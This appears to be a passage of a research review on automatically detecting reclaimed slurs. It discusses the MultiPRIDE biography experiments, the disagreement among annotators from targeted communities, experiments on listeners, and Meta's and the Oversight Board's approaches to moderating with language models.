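| LlaNa | 106 → 117 | 17 → 22 | +0.019 |
| Avahi (Claude) | 96 → 107 | 54 → 64 | +0.013 |
| MilaNLP (word weights) | 113 → 102 | 20 → 12 | −0.013 |
| SaFe Tweets | 103 → 75 | 10 → 4 | −0.073 |
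| Kenji-Endo | 95 → 105 | 26 → 97 | −0.087 |
| NetGuardAI | 109 → 101 | 37 → 96 | −0.113 |

Even where biographies helped, the improvement was small. The baseline made 44 errors with biographies and 51 without them. Avahi's system made 96 with them and 97 without, so its macro F1 rose mainly because it exchanged one kind of error for another.

Repeating a training run can change the score by as much as adding biographies did in most of these experiments. When Luca Tedeschini and Matteo Fasulo of team AIWizards trained their own baseline five times from different random starting points, its F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.03 in both languages. They measured this on fewer posts than the official test contains, so the standard deviation is probably somewhat too high for the test. In Crescenzi and colleagues' results, the direction of the effect varied. Biographies raised their system's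 average score from 0.885 to 0.904 in one evaluation on the training data, but lowered its score from 0.957 to 0.902 on 218 posts they had set aside and from 0.896 to 0.883 in the official test.

Some of the pairs also differed in more than the biography. Mercurio and colleagues added translated English and Spanish posts to the training data for their text-only run, but only translated Spanish posts for the run with biographies. They credit the improvement to biographies, which they call essential for finding subtle cases. When they trained both versions without translated posts, biographies still raised macro F1 from 0.882 to 0.903, though only on a small validation set.

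The loss of 0.15 came from NetGuardAI's Spanish system, and it looks more like a training failure than an effect of the biographies' content. The system labelled 189 of 585 posts as reclaimed without biographies, but only 4 with them. Its accuracy still rose from about 75% to 85%, because it labelled nearly every post as not reclaimed, which was correct for most of them.

### Why biographies helped so little

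The NetGuardAI team's explanation is that many biographies are uninformative. Phrases like "Music lover" or "Madrid" give a classifier more words to process but no clue to whether the author belongs to the community. With only about 200 reclaimed Italian posts and 130 Spanish ones to learn from, a system could easily mistake a chance pattern in such phrases for a real one.

Visconti and Manzi suggest that biographies diluted the useful words in the posts. Theirs is one of the cleaner comparisons because they used the same type of system for both tasks and just joined the biography to the post. With biographies, the system found 28 fewer reclaimed posts. Reclaimed posts tend to be shorter, so a biography makes up a larger share of the combined text, which would fit the dilution explanation.

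Kenji-Endo handled unfamiliar symbols poorly. Its training data contained few emojis, so it broke them into raw bytes that carried little meaning. According to the team's figures, quoted by Ferrando and colleagues, 34.3% of the biographies contained at least one such symbol, compared with 9.9% of the tweets. Failing to recognise a rainbow flag is a serious handicap, since the flag may be the only sign of the author's identity. But this problem can't explain the losses of systems whose models were trained on plenty of emojis.

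Biographies may also repeat what the post already shows. In one of the organisers' examples, the author begins "as a disabled [SLUR]" and complains that Pride events overlook disability. That makes the author's identity clear, and the biography adds only that circumstances aren't favourable. Many other Italian posts are easy to label from a single word, so there are few cases where a biography could correct a wrong label.

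The reference labels might also limit the benefit of using biographies. If annotators didn't see the biographies, their labels reflect guesses about who wrote the posts, and a system that used a biography to correct a guess would be marked wrong. Ferrando and colleagues write that biographies can help annotators judge a speaker's legitimacy, which suggests that the Italian and Spanish annotators saw them, but the researchers don't say so directly. Having one group label the posts with biographies and another without them would show how much the systems could gain.

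### Estimating community membership first

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to find a better way to use biographies than joining them to the posts. Their system first estimates whether the post's author belongs to the LGBTQ community, then uses this estimate to judge whether the slur is reclaimed.

They had DeepSeek-V3.2, a large Chinese language model, read each training post with its biography and answer 1 if the author seemed to be a member and 0 if not. It answered 1 for 39.6% of the Italian posts and 41.3% of the Spanish ones. They then trained an encoder to predict these answers, which it did with an F1 of 0.74 in Italian and 0.78 in Spanish. A second encoder learned to detect reclamation directly. The system combines the lists of numbers that the two encoders produce:

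combined = g × text encoder + (1 − g) × author encoder

The system calculates g, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each post and each position in the lists. The text encoder matters most when g is close to 1, and the author encoder matters most when g is close to 0.

The two-encoder system didn't beat the simpler method, a single encoder that received the post and biography together. In the team's own tests, averaged over five runs, the two-encoder system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for the single encoder. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Tedeschini and Fasulo call the two methods statistically equivalent. Five runs are too few to establish that, because a real difference of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily go undetected. In the official Italian test, their better run scored 0.856, about 0.04 below the organisers' baseline with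 biographies. In Spanish, their better run scored 0.695, almost the same as the baseline's 0.697, but the other scored 0.594.

The membership estimate depended partly on the post, because DeepSeek read both the post and the biography. A proud use of a slur could itself lead it to label the author a member. The author encoder would then partly repeat what the text encoder had already learned. Tedeschini and Fasulo had tried giving the author encoder only the biography, but that worked less well.

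Tedeschini and Fasulo's system also labelled some obvious abuse as reclaimed, including a post hoping that the coronavirus would "clean up" among gay people. They suspect the author encoder may have outweighed the hostile text in such cases, but they couldn't confirm it. They say the encoder isn't meant to identify anyone's sexuality or gender identity, which would raise privacy problems even if it were accurate.

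### A biography compared with a stated identity

In a 2024 experiment, Dorn and colleagues stated in the prompt whether the speaker was ingroup or outgroup. A biography is much weaker evidence of identity. About 8% of the Italian training posts had no biography. The papers by Ferrando and colleagues and by Tedeschini and Fasulo print four reclaimed posts with biographies in total, and only one of those biographies names an LGBTQ identity. Another describes the author as an architect from Popayán in Colombia.

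Silence in a biography is also hard to interpret. Suppose that 40% of authors are members of the community and a third of those members say so in their biographies. Among the authors who say nothing, 31% are still members:

(0.40 × 2/3) / (0.40 × 2/3 + 0.60) = 0.31

A biography that mentions being gay is strong evidence that the author belongs to the group, but one that doesn't mention it should barely change a system's estimate. The sentence "An outgroup member wrote the following post" rules out membership, which no ordinary biography does.

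The poor results with biographies therefore don't contradict Dorn and colleagues' finding that some models improved when told the speaker's identity. The two experiments also used different labels and mostly different kinds of model. A fair comparison would give one model the same posts with no author information, with the biography, and with a plain statement of the author's identity. If only the plain statement helped, the model would be having trouble inferring identity from biographies. If neither helped, it would be failing to use identity at all.

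Even knowing for certain that an author is LGBTQ wouldn't settle whether many posts are reclaimed. DeepSeek classified 430 authors of Italian training posts as LGBTQ, but only 207 posts were reclaimed. If its estimates were right, at least 52% of the LGBTQ authors' posts weren't reclaimed, and the same calculation gives at least 63% for Spanish. LGBTQ people also discuss slurs, object to them and describe being called them. Traina and colleagues found that when a biography said the author was LGBTQ, their model tended to label the post reclaimed, even if the author was recounting a homophobic incident.

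## Disagreement within targeted groups and what platforms can know about a speaker, 2026

MultiPRIDE's organisers reduced five people's answers about each post to one label, and Dorn and colleagues told their models whether the speaker belonged to the targeted group. Most of the experiments similarly assume that the targeted group agrees on the right verdict, that the judge knows who is speaking, or both, but neither assumption is reliable on a real platform.

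### Twenty-one annotators and 300 posts

The researchers behind *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* recruited 21 people through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people who work on artificial intelligence. Each person belonged to a community that has reclaimed one of three slurs, and judged 100 posts containing that slur. Six people judged posts with the n-word, six judged posts with a slur for gay men, and nine judged posts with a slur for women. (The paper's recruitment section swaps the last two figures, but the analysis uses these.)

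The annotators decided whether each use was derogatory and whether it was reclaimed, assuming an ingroup author. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, once for an ingroup author and once for an outgroup author. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Question | Slur for gay men | Slur for women | N-word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
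| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Is it reclaimed? | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Report it if the author is ingroup? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is outgroup? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

The researchers treat 0.80 as high agreement, and nothing here comes close. Most of the values are near the 0.16 for MultiPRIDE's English posts.

The lowest values need careful interpretation, because alpha can be near zero even when almost all annotators give the same answer. Suppose each of the six annotators wanted to report 95% of the posts in which outgroup authors used the n-word, with the exceptions falling at random. Any two would agree on about 90% of the posts, but alpha would be about 0. The researchers interpret negative values as systematic disagreement, but the −0.06 could instead mean that nearly all the annotators objected to outsiders using the word. That would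 fit the views of the two annotators who gave interviews, both of whom wanted to limit acceptable use to Black people.

That explanation doesn't work for the question about reclamation. All the annotators gave the same yes-or-no answer for only 11% to 13% of posts, so they really did disagree.

Chance and Chang's audit took its posts from this collection. If it also used the collection's labels, GPT-4o's poor result on the n-word may be largely due to majority votes that another six annotators might well have reversed.

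### Why people disagreed

Some of the posts were hard to understand. In one, the writer used the slur for women and said they "want a lemonade moment so bad". One reader took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released the album *Lemonade* in 2016, and another thought it was nonsense. In other posts, the slur for women referred to a dog, or the slur for gay men meant cigarettes, as it does in British slang. Annotators left 11.7% of the answers about the slur for women blank, compared with 0.6% for the n-word. One annotator didn't want to judge posts that also contained slurs for groups they didn't belong to.

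Interviews with seven of the annotators revealed disagreements that a clearer post wouldn't settle. A transgender interviewee didn't reclaim the slur for gay men because it seemed to belong to cisgender gay men, which made it outgroup language to this interviewee. Another thought that "any word really" could do harm if the speaker meant it to. The two people interviewed about the slur for women had grown up hearing it mostly as misogyny and encountered the reclaimed use later, at college and on social media. They also saw a generational difference, with older speakers mostly using the word as an insult.

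People also reclaim slurs for different reasons. *Development and validation of the Motivation for Language Reclamation Scale (MLRS)* separates three motives among gay people: regaining control, humour, and strengthening relationships in the community. Somebody who uses a slur to regain control of it could easily dislike hearing it used as a joke.

The researchers argue that disagreement is an essential part of how communities understand reclaimed language, not annotator error. The interviews support this, but the study's design can't show how much of the disagreement arises this way. The annotators had no training and saw only the text, so some of their disagreement must come from confusion about the questions or missing context. Showing the same people the same posts with the author's profile and the preceding conversation would reveal how much disagreement remains with that context. On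 the other hand, all 21 annotators came from professional networks in one field, and disagreement about values could be wider among people with more varied education and work.

### People who overhear a reclaimed slur

When annotators decide that an ingroup speaker's slur is not harmful, they are mostly judging what the speaker means by it. In *Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires*, Puchała, Bilewicz and Świderska (2026) studied how such slurs affect people who overhear them, using three experiments in Poland with 489, 242 and 181 participants.

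*Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 489 heterosexual adults thought they were testing software that clarifies speech in crowded places. Some heard neutral remarks about gay people, and others heard clips with a slur for gay men. The researchers told half of those who heard the slur that the recording came from a pride parade, and the other half that it came from an unspecified public gathering. This is the human equivalent of adding an explicit marker to a prompt, except that the marker described the setting rather than the speaker. All participants then rated the offensiveness of new recordings of ordinary homophobic abuse.

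Conservative and moderate participants who had heard the slur in the pride setting rated the abuse as less offensive than those who had heard neutral remarks. They also became less accepting of gay people, for example as neighbours or relatives. The effect was not statistically significant among liberals. The second experiment, with 242 conservatives, confirmed the desensitisation. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) had already linked ordinary hate speech to prejudice in this way, so the new finding is that a friendly setting didn't prevent this effect.

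The third experiment had 181 gay participants. Their mood fell about as much when they heard the slur in the pride setting as when they heard it as ordinary hate speech, and software that reads facial expressions detected similar levels of negative emotion. Hearing the reclaimed slur first didn't lessen the effect of later abuse. Neither kind of exposure increased internalised homophobia or reduced participants' sense of power.

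Puchała and colleagues conclude that the harms of reclaimed homophobic language may outweigh its benefits. Their experiments can't support a comparison that broad, because the participants only listened and nobody measured what speakers gain from using the word or what their friends gain from hearing it. The abstract and Petrova's article give the direction of the effects but not their size. A short clip of a stranger is very different from banter between friends, and a listener told only that a recording comes from a parade still has to guess who is talking. The experiments also took place in a country where hostile rhetoric about gay people is common.

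The basic result is still plausible, and it has some support elsewhere. In *The use and perception of reclaimed group labels* (Klysing, Braun and colleagues, 2024), 276 people read about a woman or man who used a descriptive, reclaimed or derogatory label as a self-description. The readers found the descriptive labels less offensive than the reclaimed ones, even though the speakers were talking about themselves.

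A post written without contempt can still upset a gay man who comes across it. A single reference label hides this, because one annotator may judge the author's attitude while another judges the effect on a reader. It would be better to ask annotators about the two separately. The answers could also call for different actions. If the author means no harm but strangers find the post painful, a platform could stop recommending it to strangers without deleting it for the author's friends.

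### Keeping the disagreement in the labels

Researchers can also keep the annotators' votes instead of reducing them to a majority. If two of six people would report a post, its label is 0.33, and a good model should give it a score near 0.33. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* compares Perspective's scores with such shares, using a measure called average total variation:

ATV = (1/n) × Σ |share of annotators who would report post i − score for post i|

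Here n is the number of posts, and lower values mean closer agreement.

| | Ingroup author | Outgroup author |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slur for gay men | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Slur for women | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's text-only scores matched annotators' judgements well when the author was from an outgroup and very badly when the author was Black. Every post containing the word scored at least 0.40 for "identity attack". A majority label would have recorded many of these posts only as errors, whereas the shares of annotators show how far the scores were from what the annotators wanted.

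But six votes give only a rough estimate of how readers are divided. If half of all Black readers would report a post, a random panel of six will miss that share by 0.16 on average, so even a perfect model would have an ATV of about 0.16 on such posts. The ATV of 0.14 for outgroup authors is therefore about as low as could be expected, unless most of the posts drew near-unanimous votes. The comparison also treats Perspective's scores as probabilities that a reader would report the post, although they measure identity attacks.

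A platform still has to decide what to do with a post labelled 0.33. One way is to set the costs of the two mistakes. If wrongly removing a post costs a and wrongly leaving it up costs b, removal is worthwhile when the share p who consider it hateful satisfies:

p > a / (a + b)

If wrongly removing a post is twice as bad as wrongly leaving one up, the threshold is two thirds, and the post stays up. The formula assumes that each vote has some chance of being right, which is questionable when people disagree about values. But it requires the platform to state how it weighs silencing a speaker against exposing a reader, whereas a majority label implicitly weighs them equally.

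A distribution doesn't show who disagrees. A share of 0.5 could mean that everyone is unsure, or that gay men accept a word that transgender people find hostile. Separate labels for each audience would distinguish these cases. They would also avoid the problem in Davidson's conjoint experiment, where a model could match the average participant and still underweight what Black participants cared about. But separate labels would require more annotators, since splitting a panel of six by age or gender leaves only one or two people in each group.

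Labels by audience suit platforms that let users choose their own filters. But a filter that hides every post with the n-word also hides Black users' ordinary conversation, as a participant in an earlier study objected. Filters also leave targeted users to protect themselves, while abusive posts stay visible to everyone else. Community-specific models might do better, but current market conditions discourage them. Most platforms adapt existing foundation models, so decisions made when training one model can affect many sites, according to ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a civil society report on language models in moderation.

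### Declared, inferred and unknown identity

Even if a community agreed on what its own members may say, a moderator would still need evidence of who was speaking. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) shows where that evidence comes from in practice. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined five posts that Meta had removed from Facebook and Instagram for containing slurs. Meta restored all five after the Board asked about them.

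In one video, a Turkish speaker walking through Berlin used a Turkish slur for gay men to describe themselves. The speaker's appeal stated that the video came from "a person that is part of the marginalized group". In a Greek clip, a drag queen described themselves with a similar slur. Both speakers had made their relation to the word clear in the post itself, so a moderator who understood the language didn't need a profile of the speaker. The Board chose these cases from errors that Meta had already admitted, so the cases don't measure how often Meta makes such mistakes. They also don't show whether a person or a machine made the original decisions.

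Self-declared identity lets users decide what to reveal, but anyone can lie. Suppose that ingroup speakers write 200 posts with a certain slur and mention their identity in 60 of them, while outgroup abusers write 800 and falsely claim to be ingroup in 10% of them. A platform that cleared every post with a claim would clear 80 abusive posts and only 60 ingroup ones. Tests on existing biographies, such as MultiPRIDE's, can't measure this risk, because users had no reason to lie when they wrote them but would have one once a claim protected their posts from removal.

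Users can be harmed by declaring their identity truthfully. In many places, they could face violence or lose a job if others learned that they were gay or transgender. One of the *IYKYK* interviewees reported losing a Facebook Marketplace account because the word "trans" was in their biography, so the information that should protect a speaker may instead lead a platform to penalize them.

Asking for context only on appeal reduces the number of people who have to disclose anything. Meta now lets users add context when they appeal, but the Oversight Board considers its recommendation only partly implemented because Meta didn't report which markets and languages have the feature. Meta was still studying whether to prioritize human review of appeals that cite a policy exception. The post stays down while an appeal is pending, and a user who can't safely explain why it's acceptable for them to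 use the word may never get the post restored.

If a platform infers users' identities, they don't have to declare them, but they also can't choose whether to be identified. A system might use names, photographs, friends or dialect, or combine a biography with the post, as Tedeschini and Fasulo did. Group members who fit the stereotype would benefit most. A Black user who writes standard English, or a gay man with no rainbow flag in his profile, would be more likely to have a harmless post removed. Correct guesses can be dangerous too, because a stored estimate of someone's sexuality can leak, or a government can demand it. Other users might also work out the estimate from which posts the platform leaves up. *IYKYK* shows that models do badly without the author's identity, but opposes predicting it because that would support surveillance.

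A platform that uses no identity information avoids these dangers but has to rely on the words. The words are enough for judging many posts, including the videos from Greece and Berlin, but not a short reply such as "love you, [SLUR]", which could be affection or mockery. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy allows slurs used "self-referentially or in an empowering way" if the speaker's intention is clear, but Meta may remove the post if it isn't. Users who don't reveal who they are therefore risk having such replies removed.

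### Should every speaker face the same rule?

The simplest policy is to ban slurs for everyone, except in quotation. Users would know what to expect, false claims about identity would be useless, and nobody would have to disclose their sexuality. The Polish experiments also support a ban, since the slur affected listeners even when they thought it came from a pride parade. Without a uniform rule, a user whose post is removed while somebody else's identical post stays up may reasonably feel that the platform is unfair.

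The main reply is that a ban applies the same rule to everyone but affects them unequally. It barely affects people who never use the slur affectionately, while members of the targeted group lose part of their ordinary speech. A better way to treat speakers alike is to ask whether each one is expressing contempt for the group. A speaker's identity can then count as evidence, as it does in Bianchi's account, without exempting anyone from the rule. An ingroup speaker who uses the slur to abuse another member breaks the rule, and an outgroup speaker who quotes it in protest doesn't. Dorn and colleagues' definition of harm, by contrast, set different rules for ingroup and outgroup speakers.

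Meta's policy is closer to the single question, since its wording doesn't limit the exception to any group. One of the five restored posts involved a rap battle in which a Black rapper repeatedly used the n-word and a white rapper answered with the same sequence, replacing the n-word with a slur for white people. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes both uses as self-referential. The same rule covered both men because each used a word for his own group.

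The question about contempt doesn't settle every case. A white fan who sings along with the n-word may feel no contempt, yet many Black listeners would still object, as the two interviewees did. A platform that follows their view has to consider the speaker's identity separately from contempt, so it needs a way to establish that identity. There is no agreed answer, but the problem affects only a limited set of posts, since threats and dehumanising claims are hateful whoever writes them.

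### How Meta and the Oversight Board describe context

On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board opened a public consultation on language models in content moderation with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*. The Board asks how best to enable "contextual analysis" by these models while preventing bias and invented outputs, when to send cases to people, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the models. The document doesn't define context or mention the speaker's identity. The difficulties it lists are sarcasm, humour and coded language, which mostly involve interpreting the post itself.

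CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, responded to the consultation with examples in which context exposes hatred in posts that look innocent. In one, an AI-generated video celebrates the Holocaust and uses a juice-box emoji as code for Jews. In the Board's five slur cases, by contrast, context cleared posts that looked hateful. CyberWell also warns that people use disclaimers to disguise abuse. A model trained to discount disclaimers might also discount "I'm gay, so I can say this", which would be a mistake if the speaker is telling the truth. An audit therefore has to include both posts that context shows to be hateful and posts that it clears.

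In March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years, once they consistently outperform its current methods (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the tools Meta had begun testing are built on large language models. Meta says the systems can adapt to cultural nuance, including "niche subcultures", code words and slang. But the early results it gives cover scams, impersonation, sexual solicitation and stolen accounts, not slurs or hateful speech.

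Meta also doesn't say in its announcement what information a model receives about an author when it judges a post for hateful conduct. It doesn't disclose, for example, whether a model judging a slur receives the author's biography, earlier posts or relationship with the person addressed. Meta can evidently give its systems account information for security purposes, since in one example the AI detected that someone had accessed an account from a new location, changed its password and edited its profile. The Board may know more, because it has had early, confidential access to the system. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who chair the Board together, responded to the March plan in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* and urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures.

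The accuracy figure that Meta does publish is of little help with reclaimed slurs. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The denominator is all content, most of which no moderator would consider removing. If one item in 10,000 contained a reclaimed slur and Meta deleted every one of them, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. In 2024 the Board recommended that Meta publish audits of its hate speech enforcement that were comparable across languages or regions. By June 2026 Meta had built a first version of a new measurement system but had not yet shared the data.
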